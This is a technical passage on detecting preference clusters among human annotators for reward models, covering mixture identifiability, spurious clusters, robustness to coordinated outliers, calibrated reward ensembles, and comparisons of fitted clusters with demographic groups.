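The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by assuming that people repeatedly choose their favorite of the remaining answers. Under this model, two clusters need rankings of at least four answers, and four clusters need at least eight.

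In one example, two equally large clusters rank four answers, one as A, B, C, D and the other as B, A, D, C. In a second version, the clusters rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only three of the answers, both versions produce the same data. Half the people put A above B, and half put C above D, but no ranking shows which of these preferences go together.

This condition differs from the result that choices among three answers suffice because the two theorems make different assumptions about how questions are related. Li and colleagues' theorem concerns a fixed set of answers, each with its own score in every cluster. The econometric theorem assumes that known features determine the scores, so a choice among one set of answers also provides information about every other set. Real preference data fall between these two cases. Annotator identifiers would also help, because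 they would link one person's comparison of A with B to the same person's comparison of C with D. Li and colleagues assign each ranking to a cluster separately, so they can't use that link.

The MoPLEx paper reports a simulation with two to four clusters, in which a model was trained on rankings of two to eight answers. When each ranking had only two answers, the model clustered no better than random guessing for three and four clusters, but it recovered the clusters from longer rankings. MoPLEx therefore lengthens short rankings by having a language model generate extra answers and placing them all below the ones that people ranked. According to a second theorem, the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least as many extra answers as clusters and each cluster gives them distinct scores.

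No annotator judged the generated answers, so any new information must come from the assumption that they belong at the bottom. Li and colleagues checked this assumption with reward models and found that over 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones. The theorem also covers a population in which people sometimes rank a generated answer near the top, which cannot happen in the training data.

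MoPLEx nevertheless put 70.9% of rankings in the right cluster on a dataset with four rating criteria, where the earlier mixture methods scored about 27%. On pairwise comparisons from 12 simulated demographic profiles, it scored 57.1%, compared with 18% to 20% for the others. These results show that the extra answers can help when the clusters are real. Every test dataset contained clusters, so the results don't show how often MoPLEx would find clusters where none exist.

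### Clusters that approximate a continuous range

Wrong assumptions can also make a mixture model find too many clusters, which statisticians call overextraction. Suppose that there are no groups, and that people's probabilities of choosing the first answer vary smoothly with the same average (0.32) and variance as in the invented population. Only about five of the 200 people would prefer the first answer, most of them only slightly.

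A model with two clusters fits these data well by placing about 43% of people at a probability of 0.42 and 57% at 0.24. Both clusters describe a real difference between people, but the boundary between them is arbitrary. With more annotators, the model would support a third and a fourth cluster, each covering a narrower part of the range. Additional clusters can also improve the fit by absorbing error when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong in some other way, for instance if people become less careful as they get tired.

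One alternative is to model the range directly. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let the strength of preferences vary continuously. They replace the choice probability in DPO by

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\sigma(b\,\Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $b$ is a random strength, drawn from a distribution that the model learns. On PRISM, this increased the average margin by which the model favored people's preferred answers, when every demographic subgroup counted equally. But $b$ is always positive, so the model assumes that everyone leans the same way and differs only in how strongly. It avoids inventing a cluster by excluding any group with the opposite preference.

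### Surplus clusters under priors and floors

When a model has more clusters than there are groups, the surplus clusters can either empty or duplicate real ones. Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, prove that in Bayesian mixtures the prior on the weights determines which happens as data accumulate. Under a Dirichlet prior with a small $\alpha$, the extra clusters' weights shrink toward zero. With a larger $\alpha$, two clusters can instead end up describing the same group.

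A weight floor stops a surplus cluster's weight from shrinking to zero, so the cluster can avoid worsening the fit only by duplicating another cluster. An exact duplicate does little harm, since it makes the same predictions as the original. In a finite sample, though, the surplus cluster will often fit a chance pattern slightly better than an exact copy would.

Some developers avoid choosing the number of clusters by using a Dirichlet process mixture, in which each new annotator can join an existing cluster or start another. This method is useful for describing a population's overall distribution but unreliable for counting the groups in it. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that when the data come from a single normal distribution, the probability the method assigns to exactly one cluster goes to zero as the sample grows.

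Their longer paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), extends the failure to many kinds of data, including counts like those in the invented population. The reason lies in the sizes that the model expects. Given two clusters with $a$ and $n-a$ members, its prior probability is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a\,(n-a)}.$$

For 200 annotators, a split into 1 and 199 is about 50 times as probable as an even split. Splits in which the smaller cluster has at most ten members account for more than half of the total probability. The penalty for separating one unusual person from the rest is therefore very small, however many people there are.

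Miller and Harrison's motivating example is a genetic study of 216 impalas, including a rare subspecies from a small area. Researchers were using Dirichlet process mixtures to count distinct populations in such data, and officials may rely on those counts when deciding what to protect. A tiny cluster could be a threatened population or a byproduct of the prior, and we can't tell which from its size alone. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) also found small extra clusters in simulations with 500 and 10,000 observations. The Dirichlet process overestimated the number of groups more than a model with an explicit prior on that number did.

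Many users of Bayesian mixture models ignore the smallest clusters. Miller and Harrison left open whether this gives the right number of clusters as the data grow without limit. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) has since shown that a suitable correction after fitting does, for a broad class of these models, but the guarantee doesn't extend to finite samples. In a sample of 200 people, a rule that deletes every cluster with fewer than five people also deletes real groups of four. A weight floor makes the opposite error by enlarging an accidental cluster of one person.

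### Outliers that outnumber a small group

So far, everyone has answered honestly. Some annotators click at random, and others may try to steer the model. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, study how to find small groups when such outliers are more numerous than some of the groups themselves. They write the data as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i D_i + \varepsilon\, Q,$$

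where $D_i$ is the distribution of group $i$, $w_i$ its share of the data, and $Q$ the distribution of the outliers, which make up a share $\varepsilon$. An adversary may choose $Q$ freely.

If the outliers outnumber the smallest group, they can imitate groups of the same size. Suppose that 20 of the 200 annotators coordinate to behave like two groups of ten. The data then contain three clusters of ten people, and nothing in the answers shows which of them is the real minority. A method that returns one cluster per real group may leave it out. To be certain of including every real group, Dmitriev and colleagues show, a method must return at least

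$$k + \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_i w_i}$$

candidates. With two real groups, outliers making up 10% and a smallest group of 5%, that means four.

Their algorithm allows for this and returns a list of candidates longer than the number of groups. The user supplies only a lower limit on the size of a group. The algorithm tries many sizes above this limit, estimates a center for each, and discards any estimate with too few data points nearby. The lower limit resembles a weight floor, but it doesn't add anyone to a cluster. In one simulation, lowering the limit barely changed the accuracy of the estimate for a group with a 20% share, while the error of an older method increased.

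In another simulation, Dmitriev and colleagues generated seven groups with shares from 30% down to 2%, plus 12% outliers. The algorithm did as well as or better than K-means and other common methods at locating the worst-estimated group. They call these experiments preliminary. Their theory concerns the averages of numerical data, and its strongest guarantees require the groups to be far apart, so it doesn't directly cover reward functions learned from a few overlapping answers.

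The impossibility argument still applies to annotators. Max-min training would not distinguish an imitation group from the real minority, so before candidate groups enter the objective, they need a check that uses information other than the original answers.

Random clicking is less dangerous than a coordinated campaign, but it can also look like a preference. People who click at random choose each answer half the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for people who consider the answers equally good, so a cluster with a fitted probability near 0.5 could consist of either group.

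### Checking whether a cluster is spurious

The simplest check is to repeat the whole fitting procedure on data without clusters. The developer fits a single reward function to the real answers, uses it to simulate answers from 200 identical annotators, and fits the mixture to the simulated answers with the same floor or size constraint. Repeating this many times shows how distinctive a cluster usually looks when the annotators do not actually differ.

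A bootstrap likelihood-ratio test uses the same simulations to ask whether the data need another cluster at all. Its statistic is

$$2\left(\ln L_{K} - \ln L_{K-1}\right),$$

where $L_K$ is the maximized likelihood with $K$ clusters. The developer compares the real value with those from data simulated with $K-1$ clusters. The standard tables for likelihood-ratio tests don't apply here, because an unnecessary cluster can have zero weight, in which case its reward function could be anything. For the invented questionnaire, a rough large-sample calculation suggests that the statistic exceeds 5 in about one of 20 samples from identical annotators.

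The next table compares three populations of 200 people. The last two columns describe the ten people who chose the first answer most often, which is the cluster that a minimum size of ten would produce.

| Population | Likelihood-ratio statistic | First answer, original comparisons | First answer, new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone identical | usually below 5 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Smooth range of preferences | about 9 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
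| Real minority of ten | about 16 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

If annotators were identical, the figure of 0.62 would vary by only about 0.02 between simulated datasets, so the real minority's 0.74 would stand out. The likelihood-ratio test would also usually detect the minority. But if people differed along a smooth range, both checks would usually still reject the hypothesis that everyone is identical. They can therefore rule out chance as the whole explanation for a cluster without establishing that a separate group exists.

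Passing the test also doesn't mean that the fitted cluster has the right members. With the weight floor of 0.20, the statistic for the invented population would still be about 12, which passes easily, even though most members of the small cluster would belong to the majority.

To check whether annotators form a separate group or vary continuously, the developer can also fit a continuous model and compare the two. For the invented population, the two-group model has a log-likelihood 3 to 4 units higher than a smooth distribution with the same average and variance. That is some evidence for a separate group, but the two-group model has an extra parameter, and 200 people with ten answers each can't provide much more evidence.

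New answers from the same people are more informative. The developer assigns annotators to clusters using one set of answers and then checks how well each cluster predicts another set. In the table, the chance cluster falls back to 0.30, while the cluster that contains most of the minority stays at 0.57. A hundred new answers from its ten members would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to distinguish the two results. The developer has to check the small cluster separately rather than average over everyone. A cluster that passes reflects some lasting difference between people, but that difference could be a matter of degree or a habit unrelated to the content of the answers.

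Repeated questions help detect such habits. If the developer shows a pair again with the two answers swapped, someone who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves, although they would look perfectly predictable on new questions. Repetition also exposes random clicking, but it may take many questions. If choices vary as much as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, minority members choose the same answer again 58% of the time and random clickers 50%. For ten people with ten repeated questions each, that difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. Repetition can't separate careless people from attentive people who have no preference, and coordinated annotators can easily pass by answering consistently.

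Recruiting new annotators tests whether a pattern extends beyond the people who originally signed up. It can show that a cluster came from one recruiting website or one organized campaign, unless the same campaign joins again. Finding another small cluster proves little, since a procedure that creates one from noise may do so every time. The developer should fix a rule in advance and compare the result with what chance would produce. In a new sample of 200 identical people, about two would choose the first answer at least seven times. The expected number is about 8.5 with a 5% minority and 6.5 with the smooth range, so a new sample of the same size wouldn't reliably separate those two cases either.

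### Representing disagreement without clusters

If the data can't determine the groups, a developer may decide not to look for them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions without assigning annotators to any of them. The reward functions only have to reproduce how often people disagree. If 32% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, then reward functions with a total weight of 0.32 should prefer it too. For an ensemble with weights $\alpha_k$, the calibration error is

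$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_k(x,y_1) > r_k(x,y_2)\big] - p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\right)^2\right],$$

where $p^*$ is the true share of annotators who prefer $y_1$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

This approach requires several people to judge each pair but doesn't require annotator identifiers. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations could produce the same shares, and they accept any ensemble that matches those shares. A reward function in the ensemble doesn't imply that a corresponding group exists, so it can't be a spurious cluster in the same sense.

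A calibrated ensemble can still misrepresent people, because the theory assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference on each pair. It therefore treats all variation in the answers as disagreement between people. In the invented population, most of the variation comes from individuals who don't always choose the same way. The ensemble would give a weight of 0.32 to reward functions that score the first answer higher, although only 5% of people prefer it.

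Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but that a small ensemble can come close. An error of $\varepsilon$ requires at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions. In a simple version of the argument, using the reward functions of $k$ randomly drawn annotators gives an average error of at most $1/(4k)$. However, a random draw of eight annotators includes nobody from a 5% minority about two-thirds of the time. Missing that minority barely raises the error, because ignoring 5% of people on a comparison adds at most 0.05², or 0.0025.

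In practice, the method builds the ensemble one reward function at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions usually matched the annotators' votes better than any single reward function that always sides with the majority. That baseline is easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 32% share. But a Bradley-Terry model provides only one reward function, while the ensemble's reward functions ranked answers differently and so could be used to train different policies. The vote counts were also coarse. One dataset had four annotators per comparison, so a 5% minority would have had no annotator on 81% of its comparisons.

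A further theorem concerns reward functions that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues define the disagreement score $\Phi$ of a reward function as the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator on a random comparison. A reward function counts as an outlier if

$$\Phi > b\,\Phi_{\min} + c,$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score that any reward function can achieve. The developer chooses $b$, which must be at least 2, and $c$ is $(b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for an ensemble with error $\varepsilon$. All the outliers together have a weight of at most $1/(b-1)$. Removing them leaves an ensemble with an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(b-1))^2$.

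Removing outliers is meant to exclude extreme or harmful views without losing much diversity, but a view that is only rare can get the same score as a harmful one. Suppose 95% of people always prefer the second answer and 5% always prefer the first. The majority's reward function has a disagreement score of 0.05 and the minority's has 0.95. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the minority's reward function is an outlier for any $b$ below 19. With $b = 11$, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after the removal, and the actual error is 0.0025. The ensemble is still very accurate by this measure, although it no longer represents the minority's preferences.

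## Do the surviving clusters match real groups of annotators?

Most of the evidence that clustering recovers groups comes from simulations, where researchers can compare the fitted clusters with the groups they created. With real people, they rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a cluster predicts its members' new answers or whether its members share a political outlook. These studies provide little evidence about small clusters.

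### Simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all tested their clustering on simulated annotators. Their results show how well each method finds the kinds of groups the researchers simulated, but not whether real annotators form such groups.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time, and each judged about 16 pairs of answers. The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text. They averaged the embeddings of the answers each rater preferred, added a number for length and ran K-means with three clusters. Then they trained a separate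 reward model on each cluster's comparisons. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the paper's names for the groups.

| Group | One reward model | One reward model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| First "minority" | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| Second "minority" | 40.3 | 73.1 |
| Everyone | 46.9 | 67.9 |

Separate models helped all three groups. But the groups were equally large, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can keep a small one. The single reward model also did worse than chance, so it was an easy baseline to beat.

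The clusters matched the groups only moderately. The researchers chose three clusters by the silhouette score, which compares rater $i$'s average distance $a_i$ to others in the same cluster with the average distance $b_i$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

The average over all raters, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.199, so raters were typically only about 20% closer to their own cluster than to the next one. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the low score to the groups differing in style rather than meaning. Their choice of features may also have contributed. They rescaled all 385 features to the same variance, so length made up less than 0.3% of the total variance, although it was one of the main differences between the groups.

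The adjusted Rand index between clusters and true groups was 0.443, about what we would expect if 13 of the 60 raters were in the wrong cluster and the errors were spread evenly. The index would be higher, 0.48, if one group matched its cluster perfectly and the other two were each split evenly between the remaining clusters. A moderate score therefore doesn't show that the method found every group.

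Gopinadh and colleagues claim that the gain comes from separating conflicting signals and not from the clustering itself. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every separate reward model came from a cluster. Separation also helps only if the clusters group similar raters, since random clusters would each contain the same mixture of preferences. They could have tested the claim by training reward models on the true groups and on random groups of 20, but they report neither comparison.

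### Clusters of texts and clusters of people

Averaging the embeddings of preferred answers worked reasonably well in this simulation because all the raters judged answers to the same 20 prompts. On a service where people write their own prompts, the average would also reflect the topics they ask about. A doctor and a programmer who both like short answers could end up in different clusters, while two programmers with opposite preferences could end up together.

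*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) clusters users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, by their writing style. It applies K-means to 768 style features per user, and three clusters gave the best silhouette score. These may be real types of writer, but people who write alike don't necessarily prefer the same answers. The study also kept only the 115 of 13,383 users who had cast at least 25 votes, so a group of occasional visitors was very unlikely to appear as a cluster.

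A more direct test would be to have people from different text clusters judge the same pairs of answers. If their choices don't differ, the clusters describe what people write about or how they write, and separate reward models would only divide the data.

### Clustering real annotators by agreement

Belay and colleagues cluster annotators by how they label the same texts, using 40 datasets in 18 languages for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. For every pair of annotators, they take the texts that both labeled and calculate Cohen's kappa:

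$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For emotions, where a text can have several labels, agreement is the Jaccard similarity between the two annotators' sets of labels. Subtracting the agreement from 1 gives a distance, which is used to cluster the annotators with K-means. A cluster's label for a text is the majority vote of its members.

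Kappa can miss a real difference between groups because it removes the effect of how often people use a label. In the invented population, the groups differ only in how often they choose the first answer, so kappa would average zero for every pair of annotators. Shuffling which answer counts as "first" in each comparison would fix this, and kappa would then average 0.16 within a group and −0.16 between the groups.

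In 25 of the 40 datasets, the same few people labeled every text, so each person became a cluster. Belay and colleagues could compare clusters with individual annotators only in the other 15, which had between 4 and 82 annotators. They tried three setups: separate models, one model with several labels per text, and one network with several output layers. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the 15 datasets. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Training on the majority vote alone gave an average of 53.

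| Training | One set of predictions per annotator | One set of predictions per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 52 | 61 |
| One model, several labels | 55 | 65 |
| One network, several output layers | 57 | 64 |

Part of clustering's improvement over majority voting comes from three datasets where the majority-vote baseline failed. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech, the baseline scored almost exactly the same as always predicting the most common label. Without these datasets, clustering's advantage falls from 9–12 points to 4–6.

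Clusters have an advantage over individual annotators because pooling similar annotators gives each model more data. In the Pidgin data, one person labeled 7,982 texts and another only 676, too few to train a good model. Pooling doesn't always provide enough data, since one of the three Pidgin clusters had labels for only 11% of the training texts.

None of this shows that the clusters correspond to real groups. Belay and colleagues measured how well the clusters together predicted the majority's label, which doesn't reward a cluster for representing a distinctive view. With three clusters, the final vote overrules any cluster that disagrees with the other two. The Yoruba sentiment data had four annotators for three clusters, so at least two of the clusters contained a single person.

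Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries by paid workers. Their model learned a short vector for each of 21 workers, which they used to divide the workers into two clusters. A reward model shared by all the workers predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. They don't report the shared model's accuracy on each cluster, so a cluster may simply have been easier to predict.

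The vectors themselves provide little evidence of groups. Each worker's vector has 16 numbers, and the highest similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues list is 0.45, where 1 means the same direction. Among 21 random vectors with 16 numbers each, the most similar pair would typically reach about 0.6.

### Comparing clusters with politics, age and country

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, checked their clusters against information they had kept out of training. In their main dataset, 784 people judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's label for each sentence, then clustered the model's internal representations of these person-sentence pairs, so one person's labels can fall into several clusters.

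Their best method produced 19 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.53. They called a cluster prototypical if its members' politics or education differed from the whole dataset by more than 10 percentage points. Seven clusters met this standard for politics and four for education, but some may have done so by chance. If each cluster contained labels from about 41 people, an equal share of the 784, chance alone would shift the proportion of left-leaning people by 10 points in about one cluster in five.

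Well-separated clusters were not always the most politically uniform. In the best method's clusters, the most common political leaning accounted for 51% of the labels on average, while 44% of all annotators were left-leaning. Another method reached 71%, but its silhouette score was only 0.02. Vitsakis and colleagues consider this uniformity measure largely inconclusive because it doesn't track their other measures of quality.

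The strongest evidence on real people comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had one language model read some of a person's answers and describe the values behind them, and trained another to predict the person's remaining answers from the description. To form clusters, an algorithm selected a few descriptions from 100 candidates and assigned each person to the one that best predicted their answers. The researchers tested the clusters on people left out of training, using some of each person's answers to choose a cluster and the rest to check the predictions.

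Two clusters were enough to capture 51% of what a person's past answers reveal about their other answers in OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, and 60% in DICES, in which people judge the safety of chatbot conversations. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm was not given anyone's political ideology. Many of the questions were political, which makes the match less surprising.

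In DICES, four clusters cut almost evenly across every recorded demographic group and mainly reflected how easily people considered a conversation toxic. Two clusters still predicted people's judgments better than country, the most informative single demographic category. But this comparison favors the clusters, because the algorithm assigns people to them using their own earlier judgments, while a country label contains no information about individual behavior.

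The differences in DICES are probably real, since they carried over to new people and new conversations. But they may not reflect separate groups, because sensitivity to toxicity could vary continuously. The algorithm minimizes the total error over all raters, so a separate description for a small minority reduces that error only a little. With 80 DICES raters in the training half, a group of 5% would have had four members.

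The table compares the evidence from these studies. Where a study doesn't list cluster sizes, the maximum is the number of annotators divided by the number of clusters.

| Study | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Smallest cluster | Evidence that the clusters are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopinadh and colleagues | 60 simulated | about 16 | at most 20 | Partial match with known groups |
| Belay and colleagues | 4 to 82 per dataset | 676 to 7,982 (Pidgin) | 1 | None outside the labels |
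| Shashidhar and colleagues | 21 | probably thousands | at most 10 | None outside the labels |
| Vitsakis and colleagues | 784 | – | clusters of labels, not people | Some match with politics and education |
| Sorensen and colleagues, OpinionQA | about 10,000 | about 73 | at most 1,250 | Predicts new people; matches ideology |
| Sorensen and colleagues, DICES | 160 | about 400 | at most 20 | Predicts new people; no demographic match |

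### Why the best-known preference datasets say so little

PRISM records people's backgrounds, so it seems ideal for this comparison. Sorensen and colleagues included it and found clusters that differed in whether people preferred simple or nuanced answers. But they had only about 8,000 PRISM ratings from 1,400 people, about six per person, and they warn that the results are noisy.

*Drift* (2025), a paper on personalizing language models, notes that each PRISM user contributed at most 50 examples, too few to build a reliable reward model for one person. It also notes that users' self-reported profiles may not match the preferences they apply when rating answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, at least 15 points apart. The search kept only large differences, so these cases don't show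 how common such inconsistency is.

Community Alignment, a more recent preference dataset, also has much of the information needed to compare clusters with real groups. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), it records annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, and includes a balanced subset of people who completed at least ten conversations. Published comparisons between fitted clusters and these categories are hard to find.

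DICES-350, a smaller part of DICES, would suit a test of small groups particularly well. *GRASP* (2023) describes 104 usable raters who all judged the same 350 conversations. The organizers aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, or about nine people in each. The earlier calculation gave a requirement of about 37 answers per person for a 5% minority whose choices differ only mildly from the majority's, so 350 should be plenty.

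These judgments contain disagreement to analyze. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that just over 60% were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". However, the organizers had already excluded 19 of the original 123 raters as unreliable. If any of those 19 were careful raters with unusual views, clustering can no longer find them.

### How much do demographic groups differ?

Even when demographic groups differ on average, their members may not form clusters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each on several qualities. They estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant:

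- Men rated answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated answers 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

The percentages presumably refer to odds, since they come from a regression for ordered ratings. If women call an answer toxic half the time, 18% lower odds mean that men do so about 45% of the time. On average, one such judgment from a woman raises the log-odds that she is a woman by only 0.005, compared with 0.34 per comparison for the invented minority. A difference can therefore be clear in a sample of a thousand people and still be almost useless for sorting individuals.

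People within each demographic group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

Two groups can rate answers differently and still have the same preferences between them. If one group rates every answer a point higher than the other does, both groups still rank the answers in the same order.

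Direct comparisons avoid that problem. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models in conversation. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 or over.

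These are differences between group averages. Petrova and colleagues collected about five judgments per person, equivalent to comparing one pair of models on five criteria. That is enough to show that age groups differ, but not to find clusters within them.

### What a mismatch means

Suppose 20 of the 200 annotators in the invented population share a first language, and six of the ten minority members are among those 20.

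| | Prefer the first answer | Prefer the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language | 6 | 14 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 176 |

Speakers of the language are more than 13 times as likely as other people to belong to the minority. Yet even a perfect clustering would put 14 of the 20 speakers in the majority cluster. If the developer instead trained a reward model for the speakers as a group, it would predict that they choose the first answer 42% of the time, so the six who prefer it would be outvoted again. The other four minority members would not benefit either.

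A cluster that doesn't match a demographic group may therefore still be real, but protecting it doesn't necessarily protect a demographic group. Max-min training would raise the reward of the ten people who prefer the first answer, but it wouldn't reveal whether the other 14 speakers were badly served in some other way. A developer who has promised to treat speakers of the language fairly must measure the results for them directly. Sorensen and colleagues prefer to represent people by their values, but they still recommend collecting demographic information to check for unequal treatment.

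A match can be a coincidence, especially when a developer checks a small cluster against many characteristics. The PRISM data that Sorensen and colleagues used have 20 demographic variables. If none of them were related to the cluster and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one "significant" match at the usual 5% level. The developer should choose the relevant characteristics in advance or confirm the match with new annotators.

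Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether a cluster improves predictions beyond those made from simple descriptions of people or a few of their earlier answers. They also recommend asking people to confirm any values that researchers attribute to their cluster. The developer could show members several descriptions, including those of other clusters, and ask which fits best, so that people who would accept any flattering description have to choose one.
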